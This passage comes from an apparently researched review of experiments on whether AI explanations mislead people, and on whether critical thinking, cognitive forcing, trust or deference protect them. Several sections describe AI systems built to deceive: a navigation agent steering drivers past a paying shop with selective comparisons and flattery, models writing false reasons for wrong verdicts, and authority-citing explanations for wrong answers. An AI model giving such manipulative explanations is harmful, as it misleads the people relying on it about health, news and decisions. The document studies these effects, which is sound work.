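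This experiment is the closest of these to real work, since the screeners judged genuine entries and had many to get through. However, "wrong" here means that a screener disagreed with the panel, and an idea the panel liked might still have failed. Wright also gives no figure for the increase in wrong rejections, so the experiment is better evidence that they increased than of how much. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) nevertheless suggests that the cleanest choice in screening is to withhold rationales. That makes sense only if the recommendations are good, because screeners who see no rationale have less to check them against.

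A *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople, published in August 2026, suggests something similar. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that adding explanations to an AI recommendation may do more harm than good in some situations.

### Explanations that someone designed to persuade

Masters and colleagues wrote their explanations to deceive, whereas those in the car experiment came from a standard method. They imagined a shop owner who pays a navigation service to send drivers past the shop. Fifty participants each chose from several routes on maps marked with travel times. An agent then recommended a route that served its own interests and was usually longer, and the participants chose again. The agents differed in how they presented the recommendation.

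| What the agent presented | How often people changed their route |
|---|---|
| A long, truthful but uninformative text about distance, terrain and traffic signals | over 43% |
| A comparison with worse routes only | over 43% |
| Flattery about the participant's good taste | 18% |
| General formulas relating time, distance and speed | 15% |
| A table ranking the routes by speed, with no explicit explanation | 10.7% |

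The paper's headline figure, 88%, is the share of participants who changed their minds at least once during the experiment. Even the most persuasive agents succeeded with fewer than half of their recommendations. If the table is the baseline, the two most persuasive explanations added about 32 percentage points, and the other two added four to seven.

The 32-point difference probably overstates how much the misleading explanation added. The table made it easy to see that the recommended route was slower, so it may have put people off more than a bare recommendation would have. Switching also wasn't clearly a mistake. The map showed only travel times, so a participant who read about terrain and traffic signals might reasonably have thought the agent knew something more about the roads. The drive was also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by choosing a longer route.

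Even so, the mere presence of an explanation can't account for the result, because the formulas and the flattery had little effect. The selective comparison worked by directing attention to routes that nobody would want. It contained no false statement, so checking each sentence for accuracy would not have exposed it. At the end, participants could choose an agent to install in their car, and 78% picked one of the two that had changed their minds most often.

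Schneider and colleagues altered the answer itself in their experiment. They recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and analysed the responses of 140. Each person saw 25 film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative, with the words that supported the classification highlighted. In some cases the researchers reversed the classification and highlighted the words that best supported the reversed one, so the highlighting was faithful to the classification shown but not to the model's own.

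Participants rated their agreement with each classification from 1 to 5. The average was 3.74 for unaltered classifications and 3.58 for reversed ones. This difference of 0.16 is statistically significant but tiny for opposite labels. It is small partly because the model was right only 87% of the time, so reversing its label sometimes corrected it. Adjusting for this raises the gap between right and wrong labels to about 0.22, which is still small.

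Schneider and colleagues' experiment shows that people often accept a wrong label when highlighted words support it, but it doesn't show how much the words contributed. Every participant saw explanations, so they might have agreed just as readily with a label alone. Some may not have read the reviews at all. The researchers removed people who spent less than five seconds per question, but the sample review in their paper has more than 100 words, too many to read in five or six seconds.

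### False reasons for right answers

An explanation can be false even when the answer is right, and one danger is that people will learn something untrue from it. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people in the United States to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group of 40 worked without AI, a second saw only the AI's answers, and the other two saw answers with correct or incorrect explanations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the explanations in at most three sentences each.

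The AI always named the right style, but an incorrect explanation described features of a different style while referring to things visible in the photograph. A glance at the photograph would not have revealed the error, though participants could click a button to read a description of each style. After classifying twelve buildings with this help, participants classified six more without it and then described the three styles in their own words.

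| Group | Accuracy in the main task | Accuracy afterwards, without AI | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Bare answers | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

In the main task, people with incorrect explanations were 6.5 percentage points less accurate than people with correct ones, a statistically significant difference. Most of that gap came from correct explanations improving accuracy. Compared with bare answers, incorrect explanations lowered accuracy by less than two points, which could be due to chance. Since the AI was always right, any loss came from people rejecting its answer. A false explanation can therefore reduce reliance, presumably because a reader who believes an explanation that describes Art Deco may doubt the AI's answer that the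 building is Art Nouveau.

Spitzer and colleagues write in their abstract that incorrect explanations impaired "procedural knowledge", the ability to do the task independently. Their test without AI offers little support for this. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored about two points lower than people who had seen only answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 points lower to 9 points higher. Both groups had improved since an initial test, by 11.2 and 13.8 points respectively, while people who never had AI help got slightly worse. Spitzer and colleagues report that the data didn't support their hypothesis about this test, but they later describe the knowledge as impaired in their discussion.

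The written descriptions provide better evidence of harm. People who had read incorrect explanations scored 7.8 points lower than people who had seen only answers. The p-value was 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But Spitzer and colleagues tested only for a decrease, and a test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.09. People who had read *correct* explanations also scored slightly below people who had read none, which is odd and another reason the finding needs replication.

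If this finding holds up, people can come away from a misleading explanation able to do the task but with the wrong idea of why their answers are right. An architecture student might not notice the mistake until an exam question asks for the reason, or until the wrong rule leads them to misidentify a building's style. How long the wrong idea lasts is unknown, because participants took the final test in the same session, which lasted about fifteen minutes. Spitzer and colleagues also cite a medical experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023) in which people adopted an AI's pattern of errors. That experiment is evidence that wrong answers have a lasting effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

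### How explanations affect performance overall

A single experiment of this size can't establish the average effect, so pooling many helps. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study used classification tasks and compared separate groups of people. The paper expresses each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among individuals.

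Most of the benefit of AI help came from the answers, not the explanations. Answers with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with answers alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy followed a bell curve, a random person who saw explanations would do better than a random person who saw only answers about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

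Even that small gain may be exaggerated. Haag rated the studies for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort a result. The gain was 0.05 in low-risk studies, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07, and the confidence interval included zero.

Haag estimated that about half of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The 68 comparisons averaged about 113 participants each (7,706 in total), so by a rough calculation, sampling error alone would give the results a standard deviation of about 0.19. If real differences add the same amount of variation, the true effect of explanations could range from about −0.3 in some settings to 0.5 in others. But much of this spread comes from a few studies. When Haag removed five extreme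 results, the share of variation due to real differences fell from 50% to 15%, and the average barely changed.

The type of explanation, whether feature scores, examples or counterfactuals (statements of what would have to change for the AI to give another answer), did not significantly explain the variation. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters instead. For instance, a list of important features may help someone compare loan applications but be useless to someone judging a photograph. This is plausible, but many of the studies compared types of explanation without considering how well each suited the task.

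The main drawback of Haag's meta-analysis for studying who is misled is that it measures accuracy over all answers, right and wrong, which can hide how often people are misled. Its results make it unlikely that explanations usually cause a large net loss of accuracy, but they don't rule out substantial harm when the AI is wrong. The three types of explanation it covers also don't include a chatbot's free-form prose.

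### Why the estimates differ

Studies differ in what they compare misleading explanations with. For their comparison, Matschak and colleagues removed only the reasons, while Masters and colleagues also changed the layout. Schneider and colleagues had no condition without reasons. On beliefs, Danry and colleagues' experiment on news headlines included wrong labels without explanations, which is unusual among studies of deceptive explanations.

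Other studies, like Fan and colleagues' study of wrong answers, measure trust. Schneider and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations persuaded people to trust a model that used prohibited characteristics such as race and gender. This is serious deception, but it doesn't show how many decisions would change. Schneider and colleagues also cite research by Nourani and colleagues in which poor explanations made people think a model was *less* accurate than it really was.

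In the architecture experiment, average trust was 47.1% among people who saw incorrect explanations and 44.7% among people who saw bare answers. Spitzer and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations raise trust whether or not they are correct. Yet people who saw incorrect explanations followed the AI slightly less often than people who saw bare answers. Both differences are too small to support strong conclusions, but a researcher who had measured only trust would have guessed the wrong direction for reliance.

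The age and origin of the explanations also matter. Schneider and colleagues used highlighted words in 2020, Matschak and colleagues used SHAP scores, and Spitzer and colleagues used a model from May 2024, instructed to write explanations that didn't match its answer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, the researchers simulated the recommendations and explanations instead of using a real model's output, so they could control the bias in both. They acknowledge that this limits what their results can show about how persuasive real, high-performing AI is.

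Newer models can probably write more convincing reasons for a wrong answer than any of these. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI can change what people do as well as what they say. An estimate of a few extra errors per hundred, based on SHAP scores, may therefore be too low for a current chatbot.

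Those results don't show how large the gap is, however, because an AI has several advantages in conversation that a single explanation lacks. An asthma patient might read that there is no emergency because he can still speak in full sentences, but remember that his last attack began the same way. A fixed explanation can't address that memory, whereas a chatbot can ask about the earlier attack, explain why this one is different and try another argument if the first one fails. The chatbot also has more of his time and learns what he is worried about.

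Conversation can also help correct a wrong answer. The patient might mention a symptom that leads the chatbot to change its answer, or ask a question that exposes a contradiction. Unlike a system designed to raise money, a chatbot that has made a mistake may have no goal that requires defending it.

The comparisons also differ. Outperforming a debater shows that an AI is more persuasive than a skilled person, but not how much its reasons add to its answer alone. People who already trust a chatbot may accept its answer immediately, leaving few for even very good reasons to persuade. Researchers could measure the difference by having a current model give the same wrong answers to three groups: one that sees only the answer, one that also reads a single explanation, and one that can question the model before deciding.

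## Does critical thinking protect people?

There is little evidence that critical thinkers are harder to mislead with an AI explanation, but researchers have hardly tested the idea. "Critical thinking" can also mean several things, and a person can have one without the others. One is the habit of checking a first thought, which the cognitive reflection test (CRT) measures with short trick problems. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the answer is five. Another is the enjoyment of mental effort, called need for cognition. Researchers sometimes group these two under "cognitive style", a person's usual way of handling information. A third is the skill of judging whether a reason supports a conclusion.

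### An experiment with true and false headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. In the study, 589 people in the United States rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict on the headline and could revise their answer. About half of the verdicts were wrong. The AI gave 289 people only a verdict ("This is true") and gave the other 300 a verdict with a reason.

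GPT-3, an OpenAI model already old when the paper appeared, wrote all the explanations. The researchers had it complete sentences such as "This is false because...", for both right and wrong verdicts, and kept the most relevant and least repetitive results. They call an explanation deceptive if it argues for the wrong verdict. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, which runs reproductive health clinics, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said the headline was true and described a national bus tour for an abortion campaign that would stop in Raleigh.

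The regression results give these average beliefs after people had seen the AI's verdict:

| | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, AI right | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, AI wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, AI right | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, AI wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Wrong verdicts misled people more than deceptive explanations did. Without any explanation, a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01, compared with a right verdict. Adding a deceptive explanation moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction for both kinds of headline. People who saw only wrong verdicts still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones, while people who also read deceptive explanations found the false ones more believable.

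Danry and colleagues report larger numbers for the same effect, 0.32 for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones. The 0.32 is how much explanations widened the gap between the effects of wrong and right verdicts, so it includes the small benefit of honest explanations. The matching figure for true headlines is 0.40. The 0.72 is the difference between the results for true and false headlines, though it is easily misread as the effect on true headlines alone.

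The paper's title is based on a different comparison. Among people who saw explanations, belief in false headlines moved by an average of 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. For true headlines, it moved by 0.94 and 0.54. Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive, and suggest that novelty and emotional content may be why. But someone who first rates a false headline 1.5 can move down by only half a point after an honest explanation, and up by 3.5 after a deceptive one. People who are roughly right at the start have more room to move towards error, so this comparison doesn't show that the deceptive reasons were better written or more exciting. The comparison between explanations and bare verdicts is much stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random and both groups saw wrong verdicts.

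### What changed between the preprint and the published paper

An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reported 1,192 participants. The additional participants judged trivia statements, such as the claim that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators, instead of headlines. The published paper discusses only the headline group but includes the trivia results in a column of its appendix tables. The headline results are the same in both versions.

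A wrong verdict without an explanation changed beliefs about trivia even more than beliefs about headlines, raising belief in false trivia statements by 1.19 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.38. Adding an explanation had no detectable further effect on trivia. Average belief in false statements was 3.48 without an explanation and 3.47 with one. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less persuading. It may also be that most people have no idea how many elevators a building has and take the AI's word for it, which leaves little for an explanation to add. Deceptive explanations therefore had an extra effect only for headlines, and the published abstract does not mention this.

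The other change is that the published paper's abstract omits the preprint abstract's claim that cognitive reflection and trust in AI "do not necessarily protect" people from deceptive explanations. Neither version gives a reason. The claim is still in the published paper's list of contributions, but Danry and colleagues now call the CRT result exploratory. The evidence is the same in both versions, but making the claim less prominent was sensible, since the experiment failed to find that reflective people were protected, which is weaker than finding that they weren't.

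### Checking a first thought

Adding an explanation to a wrong AI verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.26 points for people with an average score on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). The increase was 0.37 points for people one standard deviation above average and 0.15 points for people one standard deviation below. This is the opposite of the pattern we would expect if reflection protected people against misleading explanations. On true headlines, the explanation lowered belief by 0.23 to 0.25 points regardless of CRT score.

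The apparent disadvantage of reflective people could easily be due to chance. The coefficient behind it is 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.31, where a negative number would mean protection. That range makes strong protection on false headlines unlikely but leaves room for a little. (The text of both versions gives the matching coefficient for true headlines as +0.25, which would suggest that reflective people resisted better. The appendix tables have −0.25.)

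The test was also crude. Each participant answered only three CRT questions, so there were four possible scores, and people who often take part in online studies have probably seen some of the questions before. Errors in measuring a trait tend to hide its effects, so a longer test that sorted people more accurately might have revealed a difference, in either direction.

Danry and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of protection. One is that people set their own judgement aside when an AI is presented as a fact-checker, and reflective people do so too. If so, they would lose an advantage, because Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) had linked higher CRT scores with being better at telling false news from true. Another explanation is that reflective people were already about as good at judging headlines as they could be. That seems unlikely to explain much here, since wrong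 verdicts pulled average beliefs well into the middle of the scale.

The experiment's data could test the first of these ideas, because everyone rated each headline before seeing the AI's verdict. If people with high CRT scores were more accurate than others before seeing the verdict but not afterwards, the AI probably displaced their judgement. If they were no more accurate to begin with, the researchers learned little about this sample from three CRT questions. Neither version reports that comparison.

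The results for trust are clearer. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to believe its wrong verdicts. Someone one standard deviation above average in trust rated false headlines 0.32 points higher than someone with average trust after a bare wrong verdict, and 0.35 points higher after a wrong verdict with an explanation. So the explanation added about the same amount to belief in false headlines for trusting people as for everyone else. But people answered the trust questionnaire after the headlines, so accepting the verdicts may have raised their trust rather than resulted from it.

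Participants also rated how much they knew about each headline's topic, and this time the interaction was significant. On false headlines, a deceptive explanation added 0.34 points for people who rated their knowledge one standard deviation above average and 0.12 for people one standard deviation below. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a cause. But participants gave these ratings after reading the explanation, and someone who has just read about a bus tour with a stop in Raleigh may feel better informed. The coefficient for knowledge is also similar in size to the one for the CRT, which was not significant. They are 0.18 (standard error 0.08) and 0.13 (standard error 0.09). The result for knowledge did not recur with trivia.

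### Enjoying mental effort

Both versions of the headline paper announce an analysis of need for cognition, but neither reports a result. Cau and Spano (2025) did study this trait in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. Some people worked alone, and some saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy. The rest saw all of this plus one of four kinds of explanation: similar past applications, SHAP scores, an if-then rule, or changes to the application that would have reversed the prediction. The AI was wrong about three of the eight loans, although participants read that it had been about 83% accurate in testing.

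Cau and Spano expected people who enjoy mental effort to get more out of the explanations and so decide better. They split participants at the middle score of a six-question scale and found almost no difference between the two groups. High scorers' odds of a right decision were 1.03 times those of low scorers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 1.25. If low scorers got 60% of the loans right, that interval would put high scorers between four percentage points worse and five better. The two groups also found the task about equally difficult. Using the full range of scores instead of two groups did not change either result.

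Both groups also said they had paid most attention to the applicant's details, then to the explanation, and least to the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano had predicted that people who dislike effort would rank the AI's prediction and confidence above its explanation. If people reported this accurately, those low in need for cognition do not simply skip explanations. However, such rankings are a poor guide to what influenced people, since AI confidence was in the lowest-ranked category but had a large effect on how often they agreed with the AI.

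This experiment is weaker evidence about misleading explanations than its size suggests. The main comparison between high and low scorers counted correct decisions across all eight loans, which can hide a difference in how often the three wrong recommendations misled each group. The explanations were also ordinary outputs of standard methods, so no group read reasons designed to support a wrong answer.

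A study that Cau and Spano describe comes closer to the right comparison. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI, with and without explanations, and looked at whether need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on over-reliance. They found no evidence that it did when the mazes were hard, and suspected the task was so difficult that even people who enjoy thinking gave up and followed the AI. Cau and Spano similarly propose that differences in need for cognition shrink as tasks become more complex, to account for their own result. That could be right, but the data would look the same if need for cognition had no effect at all.

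Results in easier settings aren't consistent either. In a music recommendation experiment by Martijn Millecamp and colleagues (2019), explanations made people low in need for cognition more confident about their playlists and people high in it less confident. A follow-up a year later found that need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived explanations. The researchers thought this might be because the follow-up always displayed the explanations, whereas users of the earlier system had to open them. Cau and Spano take up the idea that the trait matters mainly when a system makes people do some work.

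### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt people's quick acceptance of an AI's answer. The most common version requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Others make people wait for the AI's answer, or show it only if they ask. These designs are meant to make people think critically when they otherwise wouldn't, so they would be useful even if no stable trait protected anyone from being misled.

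The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, which compared three forms of cognitive forcing with ordinary explanations. Participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. According to Danry and colleagues, the forcing designs made people consider the explanations more thoughtfully and significantly reduced over-reliance. People also found the designs more demanding, which may discourage them from using such a system in real life.

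The benefits were uneven. Cau and Spano recount that people high in need for cognition generally did better at the task than people low in it, although they trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary explanations. People low in need for cognition found the task more demanding and the system more complex. A safeguard that works mainly for people who enjoy thinking would do little to protect others.

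Later results are less encouraging. In another 2025 experiment, on job applications, Cau and Spano let people open several kinds of explanation on demand and found no difference between high and low scorers in accuracy or over-reliance. According to three 2024 papers that Cau and Spano cite, when people answer first and revise later, better scores may only mean that they agree with the AI more often, including when it is wrong.

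Suppose, for example, that people get 60% of cases right on their own and the AI gets 80% right. A group that answers first and then copies the AI every time will improve by 20 percentage points without any critical thinking. It will also have given up every right answer that the AI contradicted. To show that forcing protects people, researchers have to count how often people keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it, and compare this with a group that saw the AI's answer straight away.

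Answering first did not reliably protect people in the headline experiment, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this. Every participant rated each headline before seeing the AI's verdict, and the slider for the second rating started at their first answer. Even so, participants found false headlines more believable than true ones after seeing wrong verdicts with explanations. Since nobody saw the verdict first, we can't tell whether beliefs would have moved further without the initial rating. But asking participants after each verdict whether they would like to revise their estimate may have suggested to some of them that they should. Asking for an answer first probably works better when the person knows something about the topic, since a guess about an unfamiliar topic is easy to abandon.

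### Judging whether a reason supports the answer

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Danry and colleagues broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion, then labelled it valid or invalid. On false headlines, average belief was 2.58 when the deceptive explanation was valid and 2.35 when it was invalid. On true headlines, validity made almost no difference (2.48 against 2.46). The researchers infer that some participants noticed when a reason did not support the verdict, and in both versions of the paper they recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments.

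The difference on false headlines is weak evidence for this. There were only eleven false headlines, each with a single deceptive explanation, and four of the explanations were valid and seven invalid. One headline with a valid explanation said that Elon Musk had offered to buy and delete Facebook, and one with an invalid explanation said that former vice-president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. People might well find the Cheney headline harder to believe whatever explanation they read. To separate the effect of the explanation's validity from that of the headline, researchers would need to write a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline and show them to different people.

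Even the labels are debatable. One headline said that Vladimir Putin had bombed a villa owned by Joe Biden. An explanation labeled "valid" supported it by citing a report that bombs had hit a highway near the village where Biden supposedly owned the villa, which does not establish that the villa was bombed.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. According to the text, this analysis covered only people who saw explanations. In the main results, their average belief in true headlines after a deceptive explanation was 2.36. That average has to lie between the averages for valid and invalid explanations, but it is below both (2.48 and 2.46). The table for this analysis also lists all 11,780 ratings, about half of which came from people who saw no explanation. The researchers seem to have included these people by mistake. If so, the estimate could be too small, because about half of the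 sample could not have reacted to a flaw in an explanation they never read. Alternatively, it could reflect only differences between headlines.

Another analysis in the preprint avoids this problem by including only people who saw deceptive explanations. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, estimate how likely the public would be to think each premise was true and supported the verdict. Belief in false headlines rose more when the premises were rated more likely to seem supportive. How likely they were to seem true had no detectable effect, though that estimate is very uncertain. This fits the idea that readers notice whether a reason seems relevant to the conclusion more than whether it is true. But the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, and the ratings came from a language model, not readers.

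Suppose, all the same, that people do discount invalid explanations. It doesn't follow that lessons in logic would protect them. If readers already notice many of the bad arguments, the explanations that still mislead them will often be valid ones with false premises, which a logical check cannot expose. Three explanations from the experiment show what such a check can and can't do:

| Claim | AI's verdict and reason | Does the verdict follow? | Is the verdict right? |
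|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Fauci won the Nobel Peace Prize | True, because he received an honour for his research on HIV | No | No |
| The Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators | False, because it has only 44 | Yes | No |
| The Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators | True, because it has more than the Chrysler Building | No | Yes |

Checking the logic exposes the error about Fauci, the American government's best-known adviser on infectious diseases, since a scientist can receive an honour without winning a Nobel Prize. It doesn't expose the wrong verdict about the elevators, because a building with only 44 elevators doesn't have more than 70. The reasoning is valid, but the number 44 is false, which a reader can discover only by knowing or looking up the right one. The other elevator explanation reaches the right verdict, but a logical check would cast doubt on it,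 because having more elevators than another building doesn't show that there are more than 70.

In the headline experiment, the researchers labeled 14 of the 28 deceptive explanations logically invalid, along with 14 of the 28 honest ones. One of those honest explanations rejected a claim about Pfizer's vaccine because the company knew of no such case. Someone who judged logic perfectly but had no other knowledge, and who accepted every verdict that followed from its reason and rejected the rest, would have been right half the time. The researchers chose the explanations to get roughly this balance, so the result doesn't show how often logic would help with an ordinary chatbot, and the experiment can't support the claim that better logic leads to more accurate beliefs.

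A reader who finds an argument invalid should suspend judgement, since a bad reason for a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. Someone who learns to spot fallacies but takes each one as proof that the claim is false may reject good advice. Training would therefore have to teach people what to do after finding a flaw, and a test of it would have to include right answers with poor reasons as well as wrong answers with good ones.

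Earlier work by some of the same researchers has a similar limit. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported in 2023 that an AI that turned its explanations into questions helped people recognise logically flawed statements, and did so better than an always-correct AI that explained its answer. This suggests that a system can prompt people to examine an argument. But the experiment measured whether people could detect logical flaws, which the questions encouraged, and a false figure about elevators contains no such flaw.

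Most misleading explanations in everyday life probably leave a premise unstated, so they are neither strictly valid nor obviously broken. In ChatGPT Health's advice to the asthma patient, for example, being able to speak in full sentences implies that it is safe to wait only with the added premise that anyone who can do so is in no immediate danger. A logical check can reveal this premise, which gives the patient something specific to ask a doctor. But he needs medical knowledge to see that the premise is false when his blood carbon dioxide is high.

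## Do deference to authority, trust in AI, personality or age matter?

People who trust AI more tend to trust its wrong answers more, but there is little sign that misleading explanations affect them more than they affect others. The evidence on age and personality is weaker. The main experiments did not measure deference to authority, so its role is mostly conjecture.

If the asthma patient cannot judge whether being able to speak in full sentences means he can safely wait, he may consider whom to believe. Deference, trust in AI and authority cues could all affect his answer, and they are easy to confuse. Deference is a trait, the general tendency to go along with people in authority such as doctors, teachers and officials. Trust in AI is an attitude towards one kind of source, and a bad experience may change it. An authority cue is a feature of the explanation itself, such as a reference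 to a medical journal or a specialist's tone.

A person can defer to authority without trusting AI. For example, a man who does whatever his doctor says may think little of chatbots and take ChatGPT Health seriously only when it cites a medical textbook. Someone else may trust chatbots partly because she doesn't defer to doctors.

### What Milgram's experiments can suggest

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far people would obey an authority. In the best-known version of his experiment, an experimenter told 40 men to give someone an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test, raising the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. Twenty-six of the men went on to the highest setting, 450 volts. Only about one in five did so when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and nobody reached 450 volts when two experimenters disagreed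 about whether to continue.

These results suggest that deference depends heavily on circumstances, and that people sometimes follow an authority against their own judgement. A patient who feels that something is badly wrong might still wait because a health service told him to. But many of Milgram's participants protested while they obeyed, so the experimenter changed what they did without convincing them that the shocks were right. A misleading explanation, by contrast, mainly changes what people believe, and nobody supervises them to make sure they act on it.

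Milgram's experimenter also gave hardly any reasons. When a participant hesitated, he used set phrases such as "the experiment requires that you continue". The closest counterpart in AI research is an answer without an explanation. Milgram's studies may help explain why people follow a machine that gives no reasons, but they can't show what effect adding reasons would have.

We also learn little from Milgram's experiments about which people are deferential, because he mostly varied the situation. But in 1966, Alan Elms and Milgram compared 20 obedient participants with 20 defiant ones, and the obedient ones scored higher on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes. The sample was small, and attitudes towards human authorities may not carry over to a chatbot.

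Deferential people could be less affected by an explanation, because someone who accepts an answer based on its source has little need of reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deferential people follow 60 out of 100 wrong answers without reasons and 64 out of 100 with reasons, while other people follow 35 and 47. The deferential group makes more errors either way, but the explanation adds only four errors for them and 12 for everyone else. The pattern might reverse if the explanation cited authorities that deferential people respect, so an experiment on deference should include explanations with and without such citations.

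### Trust in right and wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports an experiment that covers authority cues, trust in AI, education and age, but not deference as a trait. The 205 participants, recruited from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, each received 40 multiple-choice questions in random order, on subjects from medicine to history, along with an AI's answer and explanation. The answer was wrong for 30 questions and right for ten. Participants rated their trust from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely) and chose the main reason for their rating.

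One sample question asks what keeps food out of the larynx, at the top of the windpipe, when a person swallows. The AI answers that the epiglottis, a flap of tissue above the airway, moves up, when it actually folds down. The explanation compares the flap to a lid that covers the airway and cites a well-known physiology textbook. A careful reader could notice the contradiction, since a lid that moved up would leave the airway open, but the textbook's name may discourage readers from checking.

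To measure how much trust people keep in wrong answers, Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap:

$$\Delta T = \bar{T}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{T}_{\text{right}}$$

For a given question and style of explanation, $\bar{T}_{\text{wrong}}$ is people's average trust when the AI argues for a wrong answer in that style. $\bar{T}_{\text{right}}$ is their average trust when it gives the right answer to the same question with a sound explanation. The gap is $\bar{T}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{T}_{\text{right}}$, so averages of 4.5 and 5 give a gap of −0.5. A gap of zero means that people trust wrong answers as much as right ones, and a positive gap means that they trust wrong answers more. To compare groups of people, Fan and colleagues calculate this gap from each group's average ratings.

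Across all ratings, trust averaged about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, a difference of 0.37. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well. The 4.4 average is slightly above the middle of the scale, which is high for answers that were all wrong.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that trust was nearly identical for right and wrong answers (averages of 4.59 and 4.53). Those averages cover only the ratings for which participants gave the explanation as their main reason, about 65% of the total. When participants cited their own knowledge, trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. When they cited their view of AI, it was low for both, at 3.98 and 4.03.

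The small gap among people who cited the explanation doesn't show that explanations stopped them from noticing errors. Participants in Fan and colleagues' study chose their reasons while rating each answer rather than being assigned them at random, and those who recognised an answer as right or wrong could cite their knowledge instead. The ratings based on explanations therefore come disproportionately from questions that participants couldn't answer themselves, where one would expect similar trust in right and wrong answers. Participants could also cite the explanation because they found it unconvincing, so this group may include both people who believed the explanations and people who rejected them.

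The experiment can't show how much the explanations added either. Right and wrong answers came with different explanations, so the gap reflects both the answer and its explanation. Nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation, and people might have trusted one just as much.

Participants also made no decisions. The sample question asks how much they trust the *explanation*, whereas Fan and colleagues interpret the rating as willingness to rely on the answer. Fan and colleagues suggest treating their estimates as a lower bound for more complex settings, where people may be under time pressure. But people outside the experiment can also ask someone else or look things up, which could make them harder to mislead.

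### Citations and tone

The comparison between styles of explanation is more informative because it can show what happens when the reasons change and the answer is still wrong. In nearly every subject, explanations that cited sources or statistics earned more trust than those without. In mathematics and logic, equations and proofs earned about as much trust as citations. A neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or sympathy, although tone mattered less in business and politics. This fits the navigation experiment by Masters and colleagues, in which flattery persuaded few people to change their route.

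A citation can be a good reason to believe something if the source exists and supports the claim. But participants had little chance to check this, because the survey warned them whenever they left the page, and Fan and colleagues excluded nine people who left more than five times. The citations worked as what the elaboration likelihood model calls peripheral cues. Outside the experiment, a reader who looked up the physiology textbook might discover the error about the epiglottis.

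Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations are most persuasive when they resemble expert communication. Their results support this better for citations than for tone. They ranked combinations of evidence, tone, reasoning and layout by trust miscalibration gap, and the top two (0.91 and 0.86) both used citations and a neutral tone. They say that nearly all of the top combinations were neutral, but their table lists a neutral tone for only six of the top ten, and for six of the bottom ten as well.

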